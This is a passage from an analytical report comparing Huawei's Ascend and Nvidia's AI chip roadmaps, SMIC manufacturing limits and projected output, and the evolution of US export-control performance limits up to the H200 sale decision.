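| Nvidia Feynman | 2028 | – | – | – | – |
| Ascend 950DT | Shipping | 1 | 2 | 144 or 96 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 |
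| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 | 38.4 |
| Ascend 990 | 2030 | – | – | – | – |

Some of Huawei's figures are better supported than others. 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*, reports the 960DT's two speeds directly from the keynote. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, confirms that the 960PR's FP4 speed is double what observers expected. But according to *Ascend 910*, the origin of the 960DT's 288 GB figure couldn't be traced, and Peddie warns that some of the numbers still need a datasheet. Huawei also sells versions of the 950 that reach only 78–89% of the chip's advertised FP4 speed, so buyers may not get the full advertised performance of later chips either.

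Huawei originally promised 4 PFLOPS at FP8 and 8 at FP4 for the 970. Its new specifications raise the FP4 figure by 75% but cut the FP8 figure by 10%.

Huawei has roughly kept to its dates for the 950 chips, but not to its plans for systems. The 950 SuperPoD on sale has at most 1,024 chips, not the 8,192 planned for the last quarter of 2026. 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, puts the air-cooled 960 SuperPoD in the third quarter of 2027 and the liquid-cooled one in the fourth. Huawei had already planned a 960 SuperPoD for the fourth quarter of 2027, so customers who want a complete system gain at most one quarter, not three. Press reports can also be too optimistic. Blablová and Rahman expected an Ascend 920 in the second half of 2025, but Huawei's next flagship was the 950, in 2026.

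Nvidia's schedule has slipped too. Epoch AI cites reports that the denser Rubin Ultra racks have been delayed to 2028. According to early reports, the chip would have 1 TB of memory, but Nvidia has since explored versions with as little as 192 GB because memory is scarce and expensive. A delay to Rubin Ultra could also push back Feynman, since Nvidia has little reason to launch two flagships in the same year.

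Huawei's planned chips would match Nvidia chips released roughly three to five years earlier. The 960DT would be the first Ascend to equal the H100's TPP, about four and a half years after the H100 shipped. The 970 would slightly beat the B300 at FP4 about three years after the B300's release, but at FP8 it would still fall short of the 2024 B200, which reaches about 4.5 PFLOPS. In 2029 the 980 would beat the B300 but trail Rubin at both precisions. Epoch AI's forecast of a three-to-four-year lag therefore still holds under the new schedule. Somala and Bye, writing a week after Huawei's announcement, still expected a lag of around four years until 2030.

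### Recomputing the 17-fold gap

Epoch AI expected Nvidia's lead in peak speed to grow to about 17.5-fold in 2027. It doesn't name the two chips it compared, but two pairs match that figure. Rubin's 35 PFLOPS is 17.5 times the Ascend 950's 2 PFLOPS. The top of Rubin Ultra's range, 70 PFLOPS, is also 17.5 times the 4 PFLOPS that Huawei first planned for the Ascend 960.

Rubin is now shipping in volume, so the gap has already reached 17.5. The gap will narrow in 2027 if Huawei keeps to its new schedule.

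| Period | Chips compared | FP4 gap | FP8 gap | Bandwidth gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Rubin, 950DT | 17.5 | 17 | 4.8 |
| From early 2027 | Rubin, 960DT | 8.8 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| From late 2027 | Rubin, 960PR | 4.4 | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| 2027, if Rubin Ultra arrives on time at 70 PFLOPS | Rubin Ultra, 960DT | 17.5 | 17.5 | 2.3–4.3 |
| 2028, before Feynman | Rubin Ultra at 38 PFLOPS, 970 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 2.2 |

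A gap of about nine is the best estimate for most of 2027, because the 960DT is the chip that Huawei intends for training and for generating text. The gap of 4.4 applies only when a model runs well at FP4 and the work, such as prefill, needs little memory bandwidth. The 960PR has less memory bandwidth than the H100 had in 2022. For the gap to be 17 in 2027, either Huawei would have to miss its dates or Rubin Ultra would have to arrive on time and be twice as fast as Rubin.

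Feynman would widen the gap again. Nvidia hasn't published its speed, but the speed of Nvidia's best GPU has historically doubled about every 1.3 years. Two years of progress at that rate would raise that speed from 35 PFLOPS to about 100, which is seven times the 970's FP4 speed and about 14 times its FP8 speed. The 980 would halve both gaps in 2029, unless Nvidia had released a newer GPU by then.

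Huawei, then, plans to improve its chips faster than Nvidia has. Their FP4 speed would rise 14-fold in the three years from the 950 to the 980, doubling every 0.8 years, and their FP8 speed would rise 7.2-fold, doubling about once a year. Much of the difference between the two comes from extra circuits for FP4, as it did with Nvidia's B300. Huawei can make that change only once, and it helps only customers whose models work well with four-bit numbers. The rest of the improvement has to come from more or better silicon, which depends on SMIC.

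### SMIC's process and its yields

Factories make chips by projecting patterns of light onto silicon wafers, a process called lithography. TSMC prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch company ASML makes the EUV machines, and export controls keep them out of China, so China's SMIC has to use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. SMIC can still print fine features by exposing the same layer several times with different patterns, a technique called multipatterning. Every extra exposure takes time, costs money and adds a chance of error.

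SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, has half the transistor density of the TSMC process used for Rubin. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to be only about 20% denser, at 137 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC plans to introduce a 1.6 nm-class process, A16, by 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class one by 2029. At both dates, TSMC's best process would still be about twice as dense as SMIC's.

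Yield, the share of dies that work, adds to the disadvantage. If defects fall at random with an average density of $D$ per square millimetre, a die of area $A$ has none with probability

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, which implies $D = -\ln(0.7)/137 = 0.0026$ defects per square millimetre. At that rate, an 800-square-millimetre die would have an average of 2.1 defects, and about 12% of such dies ($e^{-2.1}$) would have none.

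By the same formula, halving SMIC's defect density would raise the yield of an 800-square-millimetre die from 12% to 35%, nearly tripling the number of good dies per wafer. SMIC could therefore increase Huawei's output substantially through experience, even if it never prints a smaller transistor. The assumed 70% yield is uncertain, though. Blablová and Rahman cite yields for 7 nm chips of below 50% at SMIC and 90% at TSMC, but don't give the die sizes.

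### More silicon in each package

Since density will barely improve, Huawei has to get most of its planned gains by putting more silicon in each package. FP8 speed should rise 3.6-fold between the 950 and the 970. If the 970 uses N+4, higher density would provide a 1.2-fold gain, leaving a threefold gain to come from elsewhere. Without a faster clock or a more efficient design, the 970 would need three times the 950's logic area, or about 2,400 square millimetres, which is equivalent to six dies of the present size.

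Testing dies before assembly stops the bad ones from ruining a package, but assembly itself can fail. If Huawei's contractors attached each die correctly 95% of the time, they would complete 90% of two-die packages but only 74% of six-die ones, and each failure would waste good logic dies and scarce memory.

TSMC is also enlarging its packages. Its maximum package size was 5.5 reticles in 2026 (one reticle is the maximum size of a single die), and it plans 9.5 in 2027 and 14 in 2028. These areas include both memory and logic. Nvidia can therefore use the same method as Huawei, with silicon that is twice as dense as Huawei's.

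### LogicFolding

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two layers can nearly double the number of transistors per square millimetre. Stacking also shortens some wires, because signals can travel vertically between layers instead of across the die. Shorter wires cause less delay and need fewer buffers, the small circuits that refresh a signal.

Huawei is trying the method on phones first. It reports that its 2026 Kirin phone chip has 54% more transistors per unit of footprint than the previous one, uses 41% less power and reaches a 13% higher clock speed. Customers can't get the power saving and the higher clock speed at the same time, because Huawei measured the saving with the chip slowed down and running at a lower voltage, and the clock speed at full voltage. The chip folds only its most critical circuits.

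The first Ascend with LogicFolding should be the 990, in 2030. An AI chip is much harder to fold than a phone chip. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend draws hundreds, and the heat from the inner layer has to escape through another hot layer. Yields are lower too. On Epoch AI's assumptions, if Huawei stacked untested dies, both layers would work in 49% of phone chips but in only 1.6% of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies. Testing each die first would avoid much of that loss but not prevent bonding failures.

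Huawei's phone roadmap suggests slow progress at first. Transistor density rises about 5% a year, from 238 million per square millimetre in 2026 to 292 million in 2030, and then jumps to 400 million in 2031. Two layers of SMIC's present technology can reach at most about 310 million per square millimetre on a phone chip, so the jump probably requires a third layer, denser circuits or both. Huawei describes its 2031 target as equivalent to a 1.4 nm process, but Epoch AI points out that the equivalence covers only density, since the folded chip would use more power, cost more and have a lower yield.

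China has the industry for this approach. Chinese companies such as JCET have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and the memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding, which joins two layers through tiny copper pads. Most bonding machines also fall outside US export controls. Besi, a Dutch supplier of such machines, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter. The increase is consistent with China building up stacking capacity, although many of Besi's customers there do not supply Huawei.

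Nvidia may stack logic two years earlier, as Feynman will reportedly do so using TSMC's A16. Two A16 layers would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, nearly four times as many as one layer of SMIC's N+4. The advantage would be smaller if Nvidia used an older process for one of the layers, as AMD has done. If the 990 stacked two layers of N+4 in 2030, it would reach at most 274 million per square millimetre, about half the density of two A16 layers.

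### Output from 2026 to 2030

Huawei benefits from better chips only to the extent that it can manufacture them. Epoch AI estimates what Huawei could produce using only Chinese HBM. It also splits Nvidia's advantage into two factors, how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing power each gets per gigabyte.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
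| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per GB | 2.7 | 9 |
| Advantage in total computing power | about 200 | about 100 |
| Advantage in total memory bandwidth | 71 | 32 |

The HBM gap shrinks because CXMT is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis expects it to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2028, up from 30,000 at the end of 2026. But Huawei's chip designs offset much of this gain. The newer 960DT delivers 6.9 TFLOPS at FP8 per gigabyte of memory, a third less than the 10.4 delivered by the 96 GB version of the 950DT. Rubin Ultra would deliver about 74 TFLOPS per gigabyte on Epoch AI's central estimates.

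Nvidia's figure in that comparison is speculative. If Rubin Ultra had 1 TB of memory and twice Rubin's speed, it would deliver only 35 TFLOPS per gigabyte, and Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte would be closer to fivefold than ninefold. A memory shortage that forces Nvidia to build chips with less memory therefore increases its lead in computing power per gigabyte of HBM.

By 2028 Huawei would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese HBM, about 1% of Nvidia's output. That figure leaves out chips without HBM. The 960PR has the same ratio of bandwidth to memory capacity as the 950PR, which suggests that Huawei will again use a cheaper kind of memory. If Huawei made 750,000 960PRs in 2028, the same number of 950PRs it planned to make in 2026, they would add about 760,000 H100-equivalents at FP8, or 1.5 million by TPP. Huawei's total would still be under 3% of Nvidia's.

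Smuggling wouldn't close the gap either. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. At $15 per gigabyte, the memory would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI calls implausible. Even with that much memory, Huawei would make about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's output.

Epoch AI's deliberately optimistic case for China in 2030 assumes that the country's memory makers process 2 million wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia should reach nearly 100 million in 2028, so even if its output stopped growing that year, it would still make about seven times as much as Huawei in 2030.

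That calculation assumed the Ascend 980 would deliver 16 PFLOPS at FP4, but Huawei now promises 28. With the new specifications, the 2030 range rises to 21–32 million if output is counted by TPP, but falls slightly, to 11–16 million, if it is counted at FP8, because the 980's planned FP8 speed is 7.2 PFLOPS rather than 8. The optimistic case is therefore somewhat better for Huawei than Epoch AI's published figure only if customers use FP4.

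Logic dies could also become scarce again. At a 20% yield, 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for 3.4 million two-die chips a year, but only 1.1 million six-die chips. Huawei would need better yields or many more wafers to sell a six-die Ascend 970 in the millions.

### What could shorten the lead

**Chinese lithography.** A working Chinese EUV machine would remove SMIC's most persistent limit. Epoch AI thinks China probably won't produce one until after 2030, as do Somala and Bye. SMIC would then need time to build a reliable process around it. Doubling SMIC's density would roughly double chip speed, which is equivalent to about 1.3 years of Nvidia's past progress, so an EUV machine alone wouldn't eliminate a four-year lag. The machine would also improve power use and yield, which could add to the gain.

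**Software and systems.** Huawei says its new interconnect raises a 100,000-chip cluster's training speed from 20% to 35% of its peak, 李 reports. That 1.75-fold gain is more believable than the 2.75-fold gain Huawei also advertises, because it is close to the speedup from removing communication that takes 40% of the time. If it holds up in practice and Nvidia's systems don't improve, it would narrow the gap by a little over a year. Charlie Chan of the investment bank Morgan Stanley also argues that better packaging, networking and software are narrowing the effective gap, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

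Huawei's software would improve faster if good engineers used it heavily. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. But DeepSeek intends to use them to run its models, and companies like it still train mostly on Nvidia chips, so the order should improve Huawei's software for inference sooner than its software for training.

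**More efficient AI methods.** A technique that lets models read less memory for each token would make the 950PR and 960PR more useful and reduce Huawei's dependence on HBM. Nvidia's customers could use the same technique, so the gap between the chips would stay the same. The gap would matter less to a company with a fixed task, such as answering customers' questions, if the technique made a slow chip fast enough. But a company racing to train the largest model would gain no ground on a rival that adopts the same method.

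**A disruption in Taiwan.** Epoch AI assumes in its projections that Nvidia's suppliers keep operating. A war, blockade or earthquake that stopped TSMC would cut off most of Nvidia's new chips, while Huawei, which has largely used up its foreign wafers and memory, would lose much less. Huawei could then lead in production within months. It would take much longer to lead in installed computing power, because existing chips would keep working. At 1 million H100-equivalents a year, Huawei would need more than 20 years to match the 23 million that Epoch AI thinks Nvidia made in 2026 alone. Of the items here, only a disruption like this could end the US lead in new chips before 2030, and roadmaps don't show how likely it is.

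### What could lengthen it

Delays in Chinese HBM are the most likely cause. CXMT was due to begin only limited production of HBM3E at the end of 2026, and Huawei's 2028 output depends on that production growing very fast. If CXMT's expansion ran a year late, Huawei would have roughly half as much Chinese HBM in 2028 as Epoch AI projects. The Straits Times reports that Huawei has already raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing tight component supply. Other Chinese designers want the same memory, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. A larger fall would leave Huawei, but not China as a whole, with fewer chips.

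Nvidia could also improve faster than its past trend. It is developing its own base dies (the bottom layer of an HBM stack) and moving some memory-control circuits into them. Nvidia claims this will give 30% more bandwidth than standard HBM4E (the generation after Rubin's memory) and free up 25% more area on the logic die for arithmetic. If Feynman combines those gains with stacked logic and TSMC's larger packages, it could exceed the 100 PFLOPS that the historical rate implies.

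New export controls could slow Huawei's stacking plans. The machines for a two-layer stack are mostly unrestricted, but the US already controls some of the equipment that makes vertical connections through silicon, which Huawei would need for three or more layers. Extending the controls to bonding machines would target the part of Huawei's roadmap that depends least on SMIC. The US would need cooperation from the Netherlands and Austria, where two of the main suppliers, Besi and EV Group, are based.

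## Setting a performance limit for exports

The US government uses an estimate of the lead to set a performance limit for chip exports. Exporters may be able to sell chips below the limit to China, but can expect a refusal for chips above it. The right limit depends on how large a lead the government wants, and the government's stated aim changed in 2022.

### Two aims, two limits

On 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said the US would now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he described the old approach as a "sliding scale" on which the US had to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". *Seismic Shift*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, took the new goal to mean slowing China's development dramatically, or even freezing it.

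Under the old aim, the limit rises whenever US chips improve. Nvidia's newest generation is Rubin, and two generations back is Hopper, so the limit today would be a TPP of about 16,000, the score of the H100 and H200. In autumn 2022, when Hopper was new, the same policy would have allowed only chips like the V100 of 2017, with a TPP of 2,000. (In practice the US had been more generous with AI chips than Sullivan's description suggests, since it didn't restrict the A100 until August 2022.)

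The new aim gives no reason to raise the limit when US chips improve. Taken literally, it rules out all sales, because every chip sold adds to China's computing power. A milder version allows chips no better than those China already makes. In late 2026 that means a TPP of about 8,000, the score of Huawei's Ascend 950. The old aim would give the same limit as this milder version if Huawei were exactly two generations behind, but Huawei is further behind in processing power, so the old aim allows chips about twice as powerful as the milder version does.

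### The limits of 2022 to 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set the first general limit on AI chips three weeks after Sullivan's speech. It required a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse, to export a chip to China if the chip both had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. A chip with 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits has a TPP of 4,800. The A100 has 312 TFLOPS at 16 bits, so it was just above the TPP threshold.

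The limit covered only chips that reached both figures, so a designer could avoid it by lowering either one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that Nvidia lowered the link speed. Its A800 and H800 were essentially an A100 and an H100 with slower links and the same peak speed for AI work. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that DeepSeek reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s and used software to work around the slow links.

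In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link-speed test, having learned that such chips were nearly as good for training. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself. But that would have invited another workaround, which was to sell several small chips in place of a large one. If Nvidia cut an H100 into quarters, each would have a TPP of 3,958, safely under the limit, and a buyer could connect four of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore added a second measure:

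$$\text{performance density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{die area in square millimetres}}$$

Cutting up a chip leaves its density unchanged. The H100's is 15,832 / 814 = 19.4, and so is that of each quarter. The 2023 rule sorted data-centre chips into two tiers:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
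| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The bureau would, by default, refuse licences to export upper-tier chips to China. Exporters could send lower-tier chips there if they notified the bureau and it did not object within 25 days. The minimum TPP of 1,600 excludes small but dense chips, such as phone processors, from the rule.

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below these limits too. Its TPP is 2,368, just below the limit of 2,400, and its density, on a die the size of the H100's, is 2.9, just below the limit of 3.2. None of the limits covered memory bandwidth, and Nvidia gave the H20 4 TB/s, more than the original H100. The government later required licences to export the H20 anyway.

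The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) set the December 2024 limit, which covers HBM sold on its own. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a law firm's summary, gives the limit as 2 GB/s per square millimetre of memory and notes that it also covers some HBM made outside the US. That matters because Korean companies make most HBM.

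For a stack of 110 square millimetres, a typical size, the limit is 220 GB/s. The old HBM2E stacks in Huawei's 910C deliver about 400 GB/s. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that all HBM then in production exceeded the limit, according to Akin's *BIS Announces New Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Controls*. The bureau's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* in some cases lets US and allied exporters sell stacks below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre, or 363 GB/s in this example, which is still too slow for a 910C.

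Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the HBM limit doesn't apply to memory already packaged with a processor. Chinese companies could therefore get HBM inside an H20 but couldn't buy similar stacks to put in an Ascend. Unlike the other limits, which restrict what China can buy, the HBM limit affects the US lead itself because it restricts what Huawei can build.

### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China. A chip qualifies for this review, though not necessarily for a licence, if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s.

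| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2022 limit | 2023 upper tier | January 2026 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Under | Under | Under both |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4,000 | Over | Over | Under both |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Under (slow links) | Over | Under both |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Over | Over | Under both |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Over | Over | Under both |
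| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 8,000 | Over | Over | Over both |

The Ascend is in the table only for comparison, since Huawei doesn't need US permission to sell it in China.

The bureau named the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. It didn't explain how it chose the 21,000 limit, but the MI325X is less than 1% below it, so the bureau probably picked the chips first and set the limits to fit them. The new test is harder to evade than the 2022 one, which a designer could escape by lowering one figure. A chip must now be under both limits to qualify.

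The exporter also has to meet conditions on supply and use:

- **US customers come first.** Exports must not delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity from similar or better chips meant for them.
- **Exports to China have a cap.** They can't exceed 50% of what the company has shipped to US customers of the same product since its launch. The bureau's introduction to the rule applies the cap to shipments, while the legal text applies it to total TPP. For identical chips the two come to the same thing.
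- **An independent US laboratory must test a sample from every shipment.**
- **The buyer must screen its users**, including those who reach the chips over the internet, and the chips can't go to military users.

The cap could still allow a lot of computing power. For every million H200s that Nvidia had shipped to US customers, it could apply to send 500,000 to China. That is 57% of the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Each product has its own cap, so AMD's sales don't reduce Nvidia's allowance. But an old product's allowance stops growing once US customers move to newer chips. A product made only for China would have no allowance, which on a literal reading shuts out chips like the H20.

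The bureau said these conditions should ensure that China's computing capabilities don't exceed those of the US, a much weaker aim than Sullivan's. In effect, the rule returned to the sliding scale. The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best chip when the bureau published the rule, and two behind once Rubin shipped.

### How much the H200 narrows the gap

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the B300, the most powerful chip in their data, with the best Nvidia chip that China could buy. If that chip is the H20, the B300 has 23.6 times its TPP. If it is the H200, the ratio falls to 3.54. (The table above assumes 13.5 PFLOPS for the B300, slightly less than they used, which gives ratios of 22.8 and 3.4.) The ratio of TPP per dollar falls less, from 5.16 to 2.57.

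They also find a gap of 3.54 under the 2022 limits, because the H800 has the same TPP as the H200. By this measure, the 2026 change reversed the 2023 tightening.

The calculation assumes that the controls work and that no company beyond their reach sells a comparable chip. Huawei does sell one, and dropping the assumption changes the result a great deal:

| Best chip a Chinese buyer could get before | B300's lead before | B300's lead once the H200 is available |
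|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 22.8 | 3.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 6.75 | 3.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 4.3 | 3.4 |

For a company that already has all the 910Cs it wants, the H200 is only 25% more powerful on paper, and Del Sozzo and colleagues call it marginally better. But Huawei can't meet demand, so for many buyers the H20 row is the more realistic comparison. The 23.6 and 3.54 show how far the rules changed but overstate how much the best hardware in China improved. H200 sales would probably do more to increase the number of good chips in China than to improve the quality of the best one.

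The result also depends on the measure. In memory bandwidth, the B300's lead falls only from 2 times to 1.7 times. The 3.4 figure for TPP is also already out of date at the frontier, because Rubin has 8.8 times the H200's TPP.

### Fixed and sliding limits

A fixed limit requires only one estimate of the lead, but it falls further behind the best chips each time a better one appears. When the bureau chose 4,800, the H100 had 3.3 times the limit, and Rubin has 29 times. The same limit held China to a level about two years behind Nvidia in 2022 and about six years behind in 2026. The 2022 limit was strict mostly because it stayed fixed, since 4,800 was more than twice the TPP of the V100.

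Foreign chips can also surpass a fixed limit. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, a legal commentary, observed that the 2022 rule could keep high-end chips from China partly because China had no equivalents of its own. But Huawei's 910B, from about the same time, had a TPP of roughly 6,000 on paper.

The limits set in January 2026 may not stay above Chinese chips for long either. If Huawei keeps to its roadmap, its 960DT will exceed the 6,500 GB/s limit in early 2027, at 9,600 GB/s. The 960PR will exceed the TPP limit of 21,000 in the third quarter of that year, at 32,000, but only because of its extra FP4 circuits. The first of Huawei's training chips to exceed the TPP limit would be the 970, in 2028. If Huawei is a year late, the limits will stay above Chinese chips for a year longer.

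A sliding limit avoids this problem, but it depends on how the government converts years into performance. Rearranging the formula for the lag gives the limit that keeps China $L$ years behind when the best US chips double in performance every $D$ years:

$$\text{limit} = \frac{\text{TPP of the best US chip}}{2^{L/D}}$$

For a lead of four years, the published growth rates give very different answers:

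| Doubling time | Limit if the B300 is the best US chip | Limit if Rubin is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 years (Huang's law) | 1,700 | 4,400 |
| 1.43 years (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 7,800 | 20,100 |
| 2.25 years (Epoch AI's earlier studies) | 15,700 | 40,800 |

The lowest figure would exclude even the H20, and the highest would admit Nvidia's B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000. Just counting Rubin as already shipping multiplies the limit by 2.6. It would be safer to ignore the growth rate and set the limit at the performance of the best chip from four years earlier. In 2026 that chip is the H100, so the limit would be a TPP of 15,832, which anyone can check against a datasheet.

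The controls on whole computers, which use a different score called weighted teraflops, are a precedent for sliding limits. A company commenting on the 2022 rule mentioned that the bureau was about to raise the computer limit from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops. The limit for AI chips stayed at 4,800.

### Foreign availability

Another approach is to ask whether the buyer could get an equivalent product elsewhere. If so, a ban costs US companies sales and achieves little. US regulations have long included a formal test for such foreign availability, which is met when a foreign source offers a comparable product in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. The test covers goods controlled for national security reasons. The bureau placed its AI chip limits under a different legal heading, regional stability, so the test doesn't automatically apply to them.

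The idea shaped US controls on supercomputers in the 1990s. The government scored computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required licences to export those above a limit. Ordinary processors kept improving, companies around the world sold them, and buyers could link many cheap ones together, so the government raised the limit. For civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia, the limit rose from 7,000 MTOPS to 12,300 in 1999 and 85,000 in early 2001.

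AI chips are easier to control than those computers were, because very few factories can make them. Even so, Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that controls can preserve a gap for long. They cite Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which did not stop rival industries from developing in the US and continental Europe.

Foreign availability plays only a small part in the current rules. Under the controls on supercomputers and chipmaking, the bureau reviews an application case by case if a foreign product that needs no US licence "performs the same function". The clause doesn't mention speed or quantity. An Ascend 950 and a B300 perform the same function on a loose reading, since both train AI models, despite the 6.75-fold gap. A strict reading would exclude nearly all Chinese chips.

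The bureau has also used the idea informally. In 2023 it said it had aimed its controls at "key gateway items" that Chinese companies needed but China didn't make. It asked the public for evidence of what China could make and promised to adjust the controls as that changed.

Any such test needs an estimate of quantity as well as quality. The Ascend 950DT is easily good enough to substitute for the H20. It isn't good enough to substitute for the H200 in training, but it comes close in generating text. Officials' judgment of quantity for 2025 would have depended on whose figures they believed. The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 Chinese chips looks like a token supply, while the 800,000 that Huawei probably made were enough for several large customers.

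### A limit tied to China's best chip

In July 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) proposed basing the limit on China's own chipmaking ability. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, argued that officials should compare the H20 with the chips Chinese companies could buy in quantity at home, not with better US chips (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia China Review*, 2025).

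Moolenaar set out the full plan, a "rolling technical threshold", in a letter to the commerce secretary on 25 August (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). US companies could sell chips to China that were at most marginally better than the best China could make domestically "at a commercially relevant scale". The bureau would rely on a yearly assessment by US intelligence agencies to set the limit on four measures: TPP, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth. The plan would also cap China's total computing power, including imports, at 10% of the US total.

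The plan is meant to keep Chinese customers dependent on US hardware without giving them much more than they could get at home. Moolenaar also objected to limits based on US chips because they rise at the pace of US progress, even if China advances slowly. But any error in estimating the performance of Chinese chips produces an equal percentage error in a limit based on them. If officials overestimate China's best chip by 50%, the limit will be 50% too high.

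The 910C shows how easily that could happen. The letter gives no figure for "marginally better", but suppose it means 10%. If the 910C counted as China's best chip, the limit in 2025 would have been a TPP of about 14,000. But TSMC had made much of the 910C's logic, and in December 2025 Moolenaar cited evidence that Huawei's flagship came from Taiwan and South Korea (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2025). If the 910B was the best chip China could make alone, the limit should have been about 6,600. The choice of margin also matters. With a 25% margin, a limit based on the 910C would have been just high enough in TPP to allow the H200.

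If officials discover that the limit is too high, they can lower it, but they can't recall the chips already sold. A limit that is too low costs US companies sales until the bureau raises it, which it can do the following year. For anyone who shares the committee's aim, this is a reason to choose a limit near the low end of the range when the evidence is poor.

The bureau should require an exported chip to be close to a single Chinese chip on all four measures, rather than to the best Chinese figure on each. In 2027 Huawei's best chip on TPP will probably be the 960PR, and its best on memory bandwidth the 960DT. Combining the best figures would describe a chip that Huawei doesn't plan to make until 2028. With a 15% margin, Nvidia's B200 would pass the resulting limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth.

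The 10% cap depends on estimates of production, and small errors in these estimates have large effects on permitted exports. US companies will make chips worth about 34 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and Chinese companies about 1.0–1.4 million. If all the American chips stayed in the US, a 10% cap on the year's additions would be 3.4 million, allowing exports of 2.0–2.4 million. If only half stayed, the cap would be 1.7 million, allowing exports of 0.3–0.7 million. Halving the number of chips that stay in the US cuts permitted exports by at least 70%.

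Undercounting Chinese chips has the opposite effect. Moolenaar's letter used the Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 Ascends for 2025, or about 160,000 H100-equivalents if all were 910Cs. Epoch AI later estimated 530,000 H100-equivalents. A cap based on the lower figure would have let in the equivalent of 370,000 extra H200s. TSMC made many of the dies, but the chips still add to China's computing power. Officials would therefore have to count the 910C towards China's total but leave it out when they set the limit on quality.

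## Deciding whether to sell the H200 and later chips to China

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. McGuire calls the H200 the most powerful AI chip the US has ever approved for export to China. Officials defended the sale with two estimates of the US lead. Both estimates were partly right, but neither covered how many chips China would get, which matters more.

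### From the H20 to the H200

The approval followed a year of reversals over the H20, the weakened chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences for the H20, which halted sales, and in the summer it let sales resume. According to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, Beijing then barred Chinese companies from buying the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product, but didn't rule out purchases of chips that China couldn't yet replicate.

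Nvidia had also been pressing to sell the B30A, a chip made for China from its newer Blackwell generation. Trump refused, and some officials saw the H200 as a compromise, according to *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*, a Bloomberg report carried by TTNews. The H200 has 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A, so in that respect the compromise gave China more than Nvidia had asked for.

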